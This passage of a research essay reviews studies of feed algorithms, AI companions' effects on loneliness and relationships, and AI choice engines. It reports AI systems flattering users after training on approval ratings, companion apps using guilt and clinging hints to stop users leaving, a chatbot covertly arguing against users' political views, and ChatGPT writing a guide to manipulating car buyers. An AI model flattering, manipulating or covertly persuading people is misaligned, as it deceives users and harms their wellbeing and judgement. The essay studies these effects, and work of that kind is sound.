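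Two experiments on X did find effects. In one, researchers used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 American users without the company's help. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the order of posts directly affected political hostility. Becker, in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, compares the size of the shift to several years of change in long-running American surveys.

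The other study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people use X more. It also shifted their policy priorities and their views on the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine in a conservative direction. The study found no such shift in which party they supported or how much they disliked the other side.

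Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not reverse the effect. The algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds, according to a summary of *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. This may be why the Facebook experiment found so little, since the algorithm there had had years to influence whom people followed before researchers switched it off.

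On X, the effect on people's opinions therefore outlasted the algorithm, but so did their exposure to the accounts they had followed because of it. To find out whether the opinions would last without that exposure, researchers would have to hide those accounts and survey people again some months later. Users who switch to a chronological feed to undo the algorithm's influence still follow every account it led them to, and may no longer remember which ones those were.

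## AI companions and the separation of wanting from liking

Kalra had to infer people's tastes from the posts they shared, but researchers who study companions can ask people after each conversation how much they enjoyed it, and ask later whether they miss it. This lets them measure liking, the pleasure an experience gives, separately from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge, as they do for Stigler and Becker's heroin user. If a companion raised wanting without liking, its users would come back more often and get less out of each visit, but the company would see only that they came back more often.

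Many people now use AI for company, though mostly not through companion apps. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8 percent who did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Of those users, 68 percent used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and only 5 percent used a product designed for companionship. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* puts the figure at 27 percent for American adults who use the internet, and about a third of those users consider their chatbot a friend. Trying a companion is much more common than relying on one. About three quarters of American teenagers have tried one, according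 to a survey cited by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Living with AI Companions*. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that only 12 percent of 1,060 teenagers in one survey used companions for emotional or mental health support.

### Training on approval

A companion's persona, memory and training adapt it to its user. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 showed how training on users' approval can go wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores replies in training with several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

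Suppose Ben writes that he is leaving his job tomorrow to become a street musician. In this invented example, the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 4, while predicted thumbs-up ratings give them 3 and 9. The candid reply wins on the main signal alone, but the flattering reply wins once the ratings count for more than 40 percent of the total, even though nobody decided that the model should flatter Ben.

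The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The small group of users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' ratings. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

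The company corrected this mistake quickly because the behaviour was easy to notice. A milder version, which people enjoyed at first and tired of over a month, would have passed the same tests and might have stayed. Warmth and flattery also seem to go together. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model from very cold to very warm, its average sycophancy score rose from 37 to 89 percent.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

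De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied a more direct way of prolonging use. People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app, which lets the software detect when they are about to leave. They did so in 12 to 23 percent of the conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six popular apps, and ended each with a goodbye. Two of them classified the replies. They found six manipulative tactics, including suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, and implying that the departure would hurt. The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 27 percent on Character.ai and 14 percent on Chai,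 an average of 37 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and at the time it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. This result fits McCord and Koralus's argument about funding, but it comes from a single app.

An audit of replies can't show why the apps produced them. A company may have written the tactic into the model's instructions or trained it to keep users on the app. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, so the model may also have been imitating clingy characters from fiction. Some users may enjoy a possessive character.

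De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

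| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds before leaving | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about an unanswered question | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

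The hint kept people talking longest, but not because they were enjoying themselves. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity, a form of wanting, from 52 to 68 points after a 15-minute conversation. Liking did not rise, since people expected to enjoy continuing about as much with the hint (57 points) as without it (58). In the first experiment, three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative message repeated that they intended to leave, and many were only being polite.

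The effect is small in absolute terms, less than a minute and a half, and almost anyone would answer a person who had one more thing to say. The last column matters more for condition 2, that people can see and choose among rival offers. Competition should discourage an app from grabbing people's arms, because users say they would leave. It does not discourage the hint in the same way, because the hint worked best and did not make people more inclined to leave.

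### A month with a warmer or colder model

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative trials of how liking and wanting change over weeks. They took an existing language model, Llama-3.1-70B, and made it warmer or colder by altering its internal calculations. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers before it chooses its next word. The researchers trained another such list, called a steering vector, and added a multiple of it partway through:

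$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. At the highest dose, $\lambda = 1$, the model acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. It joked, displayed emotion, claimed to have lived through things and showed signs of interest in the user. At $\lambda = -1$ it was formal and distant. A written instruction would have been easier than steering, but users can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked a steered model to change its manner, its score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models following instructions.

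In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses, a topic (emotional matters or UK policy), and a model with or without summaries of their earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered another survey after a month without the model.

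The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones in the main trial.

| Rating out of 100 | Average lead of the warmer versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpfulness | 0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Felt understanding | 10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmth |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmth |
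| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Surveyed only at the start and end |

The warmer versions' lead in engagingness shrank as their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the colder versions rose by 0.19. At those rates, the two would have been rated equally engaging after about twelve more sessions, though the trends might not have continued.

The evidence about wanting is weaker, because it depends on how the researchers measured wanting. Their main measure was sadness at the end of each week, which they call separation distress. It rose by about two points a week, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. That rise may partly reflect sadness at an ending, which people can feel even about a course they had begun to find dull. Intentions are closer to wanting in the ordinary sense. A month with a warmer model raised them by about six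 points, while a single session had no clear effect a month later. This is a measurable influence on what people want next, but it falls far short of determining what they want, which is what condition 1 rules out.

The researchers also gave people the chance to say goodbye to the model at the end, which took extra time. Forty-four percent did so, and the average rate did not clearly differ between warm and cold versions. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison is only suggestive.

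Averages can hide people whose wanting and liking moved in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by their individual trends.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45% | 14% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 18% |

The 23 percent whose wanting rose while their liking fell are the worrying group, but some of them would show this pattern by chance, because ratings vary from day to day. The difference between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, because chance should affect both equally. For every 23 people who had a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who had a warmer version and discussed emotional matters, instead of a colder version and policy, about one more did.

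Engagingness, sadness at parting and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people find extreme warmth from a machine unsettling. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become warmer each year, with the typical 2025 model matching a dose of 0.28. These results suggest that a company that made its model somewhat warmer would increase both its appeal and its users' attachment.

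### How little memory mattered

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model a memory of its user had no effect on how likeable or engaging people found it. People did notice the difference, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. Even among people whose model remembered nothing, those with a warmer version rated its memory 13 points higher.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. So a good part of how well a companion seems to suit its user may come from the user. That would help condition 2, because people could switch suppliers without losing as much as they feared. But the convergence may only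 mean that people get used to any chatbot and then rate it in their usual way.

However, users object to losing a particular model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, complaints led the company to restore it for a time (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *She's Like a Person but Better*).

### Why first ratings overstate lasting approval

Developers usually train models on ratings of single conversations, where a warm model has its greatest advantage. In the main trial, the warm model's lead fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, which suggests that these ratings exaggerate its advantage almost threefold.

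Suppose a developer must choose between a warm model and a plainer, more accurate one, and users value the extra accuracy at 6 points in every session. The warm model scores 5 points higher in a test of first conversations, but 2 points lower in a test of twentieth conversations. Choosing the warm model based on the first test would be the error that Samsun Knight calls myopia, and a developer could make it even if the test measured each first conversation perfectly.

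The result is limited, because people still found the warmer versions more engaging on the last day. If nothing else mattered, the first ratings would have led to the same choice of model as the last ones. The trial paid participants to return, and about nine in ten of those who started finished the month, so it included ratings from people who might otherwise have quit. On a real app, people who tired of the warm model would stop using and rating it, so the company's remaining ratings could stay high while approval fell.

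### Whether fading novelty is normal

Excitement that fades while attachment grows is little cause for alarm, since the same thing happens in good marriages and old friendships. In their tenth year together, a couple may find each other less thrilling than they once did but be more upset to part. People wouldn't take this as a sign that the couple's wanting had separated from their liking in an unhealthy way.

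Kirk and colleagues accept this and point to two differences. As a friendship deepens, people usually feel better understood, but in the trial that feeling fell by about 1.7 points a week. Good relationships also benefit people, but using the warmer versions rather than the colder ones made no difference to a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being, or to a score for loneliness and social connection. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small effects. People did feel slightly better straight after talking to a warmer version, but that gain also shrank over the month.

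These replies are reasonable, but the trial had no human partners for comparison. A month of ten-minute conversations with a new acquaintance might not improve anyone's depression score either, and people may feel a little less understood by an acquaintance after the good first impression fades. *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the right comparison. Participants texted either a chatbot or a randomly chosen peer every day, and texting the peer reduced loneliness more. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, though, the human pairs had briefly met in person first, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Nobody seems to have tracked liking, wanting and feeling understood over the same weeks with a human partner.

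### Randomised evidence on loneliness and well-being

The best evidence that companions help concerns short-term relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and others, reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. According to the review, it also relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and the relief also appeared in a week-long test. It worked mainly because people felt heard. The review also describes a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved college students' emotional and general well-being relative to students who did not get the app.

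The results from Kirk and colleagues contradict this less than they seem to. Everyone in their main trial talked to an AI, so finding no difference between warm and cold versions does not show that talking to an AI has no effect. To judge that, they had to compare the two trials. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with about the same emotional health as people who had a single session, while those who discussed policy did somewhat better. Within the main trial, which assigned topics at random, people who discussed their emotions also did slightly worse than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A companion could therefore relieve loneliness for an evening without leaving someone less lonely a month later. Talking about a problem every day may also keep someone thinking about it.

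In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or, as a control, play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With only about ninety people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

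Some participants did report effects. Those who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their dealings with other people. The researchers measured impact as each answer's distance from neutral, so a greater impact could be good or bad. This finding is also correlational, because nobody randomly assigned people to see Replika as humanlike.

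*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, later examined 36,027 turns of conversation from 52 of the Replika users. How much people liked the chatbot did not correlate with their well-being, though 52 people are too few to rule out a modest link. Those who liked it more tended to treat it as someone close, but also expressed more distress and criticised themselves more. Falling self-esteem and social health were associated with a largely different set of signs of distress. A developer who trained on users' satisfaction would therefore have learned little about which conversations were doing them good.

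*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the other trials, which also found little effect. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The kind of chatbot and conversation they assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so like the main trial of Kirk and colleagues, it could only compare one way of using AI with another.

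### What goes with heavier use

Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever kind they had been given. Because the amount of use was not randomly assigned, heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. Ana may chat for an hour a night because she has just lost a friend, and she would then be both a heavy user and lonely even if the chatbot were helping her.

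Longer studies of ordinary users have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship and confiding in it a year later, even after controlling for how much they did so at first. Continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being, and heavy users spent less time with other people in person.

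Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains the lower well-being, but their estimates don't support this. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive had 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact. Each standard deviation less contact was associated with 0.15 standard deviations lower well-being. Lower contact therefore accounts for a well-being difference of 0.17 × 0.15, or about 0.025 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The remaining link between intensity of use and well-being is more than twice as large, at 0.06 standard deviations, although it could be due to chance.

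The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second round of the survey, so the data can't show whether heavy use came before or after the loss of contact. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not return for that round, mostly because they had left the site the researchers recruited from. Those who returned had started with lower well-being than those who did not, and the researchers adjusted for this as far as their data allowed.

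People with few social ties have the most reason to try an AI companion, but they may also be more vulnerable than other users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes earlier research from the same laboratory, which found lower well-being among people with few ties who sought emotional support from companions.

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year to examine whether chatbot use precedes loneliness or follows it. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but not the reverse. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.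 The results from the broader measure fit the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots, while those from the single question leave open whether chatbots then make some of them lonelier.

An experiment like the one by Allcott and colleagues, who paid people to spend less time on their phones, could separate wanting from liking. Researchers could pay a random half of a group of heavy companion users to stay away for a month, then compare the two halves on loneliness and time spent with other people. They could also record how many people went back after the payments stopped, which would measure wanting by behavior, and how much those people enjoyed it.

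## How companions affect what people expect of others and what they believe

A woman who is thinking of leaving her boyfriend might ask her sister, an old friend and an AI companion for advice. Under condition 3, Hayek relied on people like the sister and the friend to offset a supplier's influence. The companion complicates this because it plays the role of another person but is a supplier's product.

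Friends have wants of their own, so they get bored, change the subject and sometimes say no. Muldoon and Parke (2025) point out in *Cruel companionship* that an AI companion has no needs or vulnerabilities. Its users never have to look after it, and they miss the friction and honest feedback that people learn from.

A companion also adapts to its user. One 18-year-old told a chatbot that she loved it. For three or four days its replies gently turned her down and suggested she love someone in the real world, but she kept asking until it agreed to be with her. A person might also have given in, but could have kept refusing.

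A companion's replies therefore depend heavily on the user and the company that built it, neither of which is an independent third party. But its model also learned from text written by a vast number of people. For someone who grew up among people who never listened to one another, a companion may provide the first example of attentive conversation.

### What users say they learned about partners

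The 18-year-old was one of 16 people Chen and Hiniker interviewed by video in spring and summer 2026 for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026). The participants came from the United States and other countries, and all had been in a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Twelve also annotated screenshots of important moments.

Some said the companion had shown them what to look for in a partner. One woman, whose former boyfriend never listened, found that a chatbot did and decided to look for a man who would. Another had picked a companion without knowing it was based on a possessive character from a book, and said she would now watch for possessiveness in anyone she dated. These accounts meet two of the tests of refinement, because the women notice something they used to miss and are glad of it. It is less clear whether the change lasts, because ten of the 16 were still in their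 AI relationship.

Other participants described standards that no person could meet. One man treated the chatbot Grok as a model of perfection and said this made other people's bad qualities stand out. Another wished for a partner who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. One woman had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Another said she could accept a marriage arranged by her family, even without love, because she had already had an ideal relationship with her companion.

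Both kinds of change could occur in the same person. A woman from a family prone to anger said her companion had taught her to pause and name her feelings before she acted on them. She also said that months of one-sided validation had made her worse at comforting other people.

Higher standards are not necessarily a bad sign. A wine drinker who no longer enjoys cheap wine can still buy good wine, and someone who learns to want a partner who listens can hope to find one. But someone who learns to want unconditional acceptance at any hour can't expect it from another person, because other people have wants of their own.

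Some users judge companions by the standard of human courtship, rather than the reverse, and find them lacking. Lai and Cheon (2026), in *Fast-food Intimacy*, interviewed 16 people, mostly women, who used an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul. It confessed its love almost at once and used pet names from the first or second exchange. Many of the women found this inauthentic because they expected a relationship to develop gradually. They also had to remind it of past conversations and reword messages to get around the app's filters.

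Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI for *The AI Amplifier Effect* and concluded that a companion intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. This could explain why experiences differ so much. The conclusion is plausible but hard to test with interviews. Someone who was already withdrawing from friends might have withdrawn further even without a chatbot, and would give much the same account whether or not the chatbot contributed.

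A fourth study, *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), covers people who became attached to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of those interviewed first used them for work or writing, or out of curiosity.

| Researchers | People interviewed | Where | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Hiniker | 16 | United States and other countries | Annotated screenshots |
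| Lai and Cheon | 16 | China | The AI boyfriend's public posts, one researcher's diary |
| Pang and colleagues | 30 | A Chinese-language online community | Observation of the community |
| Lee and colleagues | 13 | North and South America, Europe, Oceania | 43 survey responses, 41,867 Reddit posts and comments |

Interviews like these can show that an effect is possible, what it feels like and how it might come about, but not how common it is. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online forums and by writing to people who had spoken publicly about their relationships. Such a sample is unlikely to include people who tried a companion for one evening and deleted it, or people too ashamed to discuss using one.

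Interviews are also weak evidence about causes, as Chen and Hiniker acknowledge. The woman who now wants a man who listens might have learned that from the boyfriend who didn't listen, rather than from her AI companion. Participants also said they had become better partners, but the researchers didn't check this with their partners.

### Flattery, friends and quarrels

Experiments can test parts of these accounts. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, in twelve conversations over three weeks.

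At the end of the study, people with the flattering chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for people with the neutral chatbot. The flattering chatbot's users were also less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral chatbot's users (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the narrower gap in feeling understood explains about two fifths of the difference in satisfaction. This fits the idea that a companion can raise the standard by which people judge their friends, but the effect is small. Because the comparison is between two chatbots, it can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it.

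People who used the flattering chatbot still preferred to ask friends or family for advice rather than the chatbot, but by a smaller margin than people who used the neutral one. This matters for condition 3 because friends can offset a supplier's influence only if people keep consulting them.

Advice from a flattering chatbot can affect how people handle a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing version were 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair things.

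In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Reading a reply that took their side lowered their willingness to make amends by 28 percent in one experiment and 21 percent in the other. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had read such a reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. Yet people rated the replies that took their side as better and were more willing to come back.

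The comparison probably exaggerates the harm that flattery alone does, because the other version was critical, not neutral. Suppose Ana has quarrelled with her sister and, before taking any advice, would rate her willingness to apologise at 5 out of 7. The half-point gap in the experiment with real conflicts could mean that flattery would lower her rating to 4.5, or that criticism would raise it to 5.5. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with a neutral chatbot and found that one flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism accounts for part of the gap.

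How much of the gap matters depends on what the chatbot replaces. Ana loses the whole half point if she would otherwise have asked a friend who would have told her she was wrong, but only the part caused by flattery if she would have asked nobody.

A flattering friend can do the same damage. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person, the flattery affected their judgement just as much. Chatbots differ mainly in how often they flatter. The eleven models the researchers tested endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In 2,000 disputes where Reddit users had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51 percent of the time. But strangers on Reddit are probably harsher than friends, so the difference between a chatbot and a friend may be smaller.

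Giving people a choice may not solve the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 55 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful. People tried each style for only three turns, however, and the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that first impressions overstate the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot.

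### Whether a chatbot can change opinions slowly and unnoticed

Flattery reinforces what a user already thinks. Many people also fear that a company could use a familiar chatbot to move users gradually towards the company's views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

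The researchers built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and participants spent four weeks getting to know it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions were to argue briefly, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The others had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

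| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Typical number of words about the policy in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 1-point shift could be due to chance, though a finer measure based on three questions detected a small effect. The 21-point shift may overstate the lasting effect of open persuasion, because the survey measured it straight after the conversation. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Three weeks later, about three fifths of the effect remained. If the effect of open persuasion faded at the same rate, about 13 points would remain after three weeks.

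Covert persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up the policy. It did so in only 3.4 percent of the treated group's conversations, and 40 percent of that group never encountered the policy. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because even after adjusting for who received the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. People whose conversations offered more openings also heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

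These results count against the idea that small nudges add up. The researchers found no growing effect in weekly surveys. The estimated effect was larger among people who had an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey than among those who had one within a week. The effect therefore seems more likely to fade than to build up, although the researchers did not assign people to these groups at random.

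However, a companion could have many more chances to influence what its users believe. Few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but people with companions talk about loneliness, friends and love every day. If a company wanted its users to believe that other people will let them down, its companion could raise the idea almost every evening, at length, while discussing a subject the user had chosen. It could argue in as much detail as in open persuasion, without telling the user that it was trying to persuade them. The test with social media is the closest to this, because people discussed the subject directly, and it found a clear effect. Nobody seems to have run a trial of several weeks on beliefs about relationships.

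Opinions about a little-discussed policy may also be easier to change than values. In an interview with Lee and colleagues, one person said a companion had played a part in their decision to leave a religion. No one can know whether that person would have left anyway.

Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid covert persuasion. Participants whose chatbot argued covertly rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They did not use it less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could catch a company by giving its chatbot the same prompts repeatedly and checking for politically slanted answers. That would be harder with a companion whose replies depend on months of private conversation.

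### Who controls the companion

Muldoon and Parke think the main danger is commercial. Their term "cruel companionship" adapts the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in its way. On their account, a company sells relief from loneliness but earns more when users stay dependent, so it can profit from prolonging their loneliness. The company can change a companion's character or prices whenever it likes, and only the user can get hurt. They also worry that endlessly accommodating female characters will teach users to expect the same of women.

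Their argument is about companies' incentives. They support it with advertisements and reported cases, but do not measure how often users end up lonelier. They also leave out general-purpose chatbots, whose makers, they think, have markedly different incentives. In the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, far more people used such chatbots for companionship than used dedicated companion products.

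The people Lee and colleagues studied described themselves as active users. Some wrote detailed instructions for their companion's character, while others preferred to see what character emerged. Participants kept documents of shared memories and used agreed phrases to bring back a companion's familiar manner. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, several copied their records and instructions to a rival such as Claude or Grok. This supports condition 2, because users who can take a companion's character with them are less dependent on one company. However, some were unsure whether the companion was still the same one after the move.

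The same accounts support Muldoon and Parke's view of who has the final say. Users were repairing changes to their companions that they had not chosen, and one described a companion as "lobotomized". In the survey, people rated the company's influence on the relationship about as highly as the companion's. They rated their social circle's influence lowest, which is a poor sign for condition 3, and some hid the relationship from family or friends.

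User control creates a different problem, because the more Ben shapes his companion, the less it can show him beyond what he would have thought of himself. Some users seem to feel this, since they counted being "called out" by a companion as a milestone and found disagreement more authentic than agreement. But a user who tires of being called out can change the instructions or move to a more agreeable model, and Ben could not change his sister as easily.

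Muldoon and Parke's fear that companions will replace other people has mixed support. Ibrahim and colleagues found no fall in time spent with others over three weeks, and some participants in Lee and colleagues' study were married and also had a companion. Chen and Hiniker heard from people who had stopped calling friends or skipped classes to chat with their companions. One woman had stopped calling friends and texted her companion every night through an exam period. But the companion also kept telling her that she was fun to be around and should talk to people. When she started college, she did, made many good friends, and ended the relationship with the companion because it lacked depth.

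## Letting an AI system make the choice

Some people now let an AI system make decisions for them, whereas a woman who asks a companion whether to leave her boyfriend still has to make up her own mind. An AI agent is a system that acts for its user, for example by picking a restaurant and booking the table. Delegating a choice in this way is the most direct challenge to condition 4, that the person does the comparing and deciding.

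### Choice engines

In *Liberal AI* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, argues that AI can help people choose well without taking away their freedom. He proposes the choice engine, which he defined in *Brave New World?* (2024) as a tool, usually online, that recommends one or more options after people answer questions about themselves and their preferences. Someone shopping for a laptop might enter a price limit of $1,200, a weight limit of three pounds and a battery life of eight hours. The law could permit such engines or require them.

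Sunstein draws on Mill and Hayek's idea that people should choose for themselves because they usually know their own situation best. But people sometimes lack information or neglect their own future, and he thinks a choice engine can correct for both while leaving every option open. It might label three cars good, better and best, or name one as best for the buyer and show the rest on request. It should also adapt to what each person cares about. In his example, given in The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change*, the engine could recommend an economical petrol car to a buyer who doesn't want an electric one.

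Ordinary nudges treat everyone alike, so they can fail to help the people they are meant for. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels affect people with good self-control more than people without it. The labels may do little for people who lack self-control except make them feel ashamed. A personalized AI system could help those people and leave everyone else alone.

Sunstein also warns that a choice engine might know too little about its user or have biases of its own, and that its designers might want the user's money. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car. It produced ten steps, such as showing them even more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price. He therefore wants consumer protection law to cover choice engines, perhaps with limits on hidden fees. In *Liberal AI* he adds that illiberal AI already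 exists.

### Buying a car

Sunstein describes a hypothetical fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more than the alternative and saves $8,000 over ten years. He worries that buyers may turn it down because of present bias, a tendency to give far too little weight to the future. He cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and others of how buyers reacted when misstated fuel-economy figures were corrected. The buyers acted as though a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4 percent a year, was worth only 16 to 39 cents.

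Even buyers that short-sighted would choose the efficient car in Sunstein's example, though. If the $8,000 in savings arrives in equal parts over ten years, it is worth about $6,500 today at the same discount rate. They would value it at between $1,000 and $2,500, which is still more than the extra $800 the car costs. The choice engine would matter more to Carla if the efficient car cost $3,000 extra, because a short-sighted Carla choosing on her own would then reject a car that would leave her about $3,500 better off.

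An AI system can't simply treat someone who buys a car that uses more fuel as short-sighted, because she may just like that car more. Sunstein reports other research in which buyers paid close attention to fuel costs, and in which explaining those costs to people did not change the cars they chose.

Buying a car involves several tasks, and Carla could delegate some of them and keep the rest.

| Task | What she could learn by doing it herself |
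|---|---|
| Working out fuel and repair costs | How to compare costs over time |
| Finding cars that meet her needs | What kinds of car exist, including some she hadn't thought of |
| Weighing space, speed, price and emissions | What she cares about, and how much |
| Making the final choice | How good her judgement was, once she has lived with the car |

Mill wanted people to remove needless difficulties, so he would probably have let a machine do the fuel calculations. Weighing speed against emissions is much closer to what he meant by practice in desiring what is best.

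### What choosing does to the chooser

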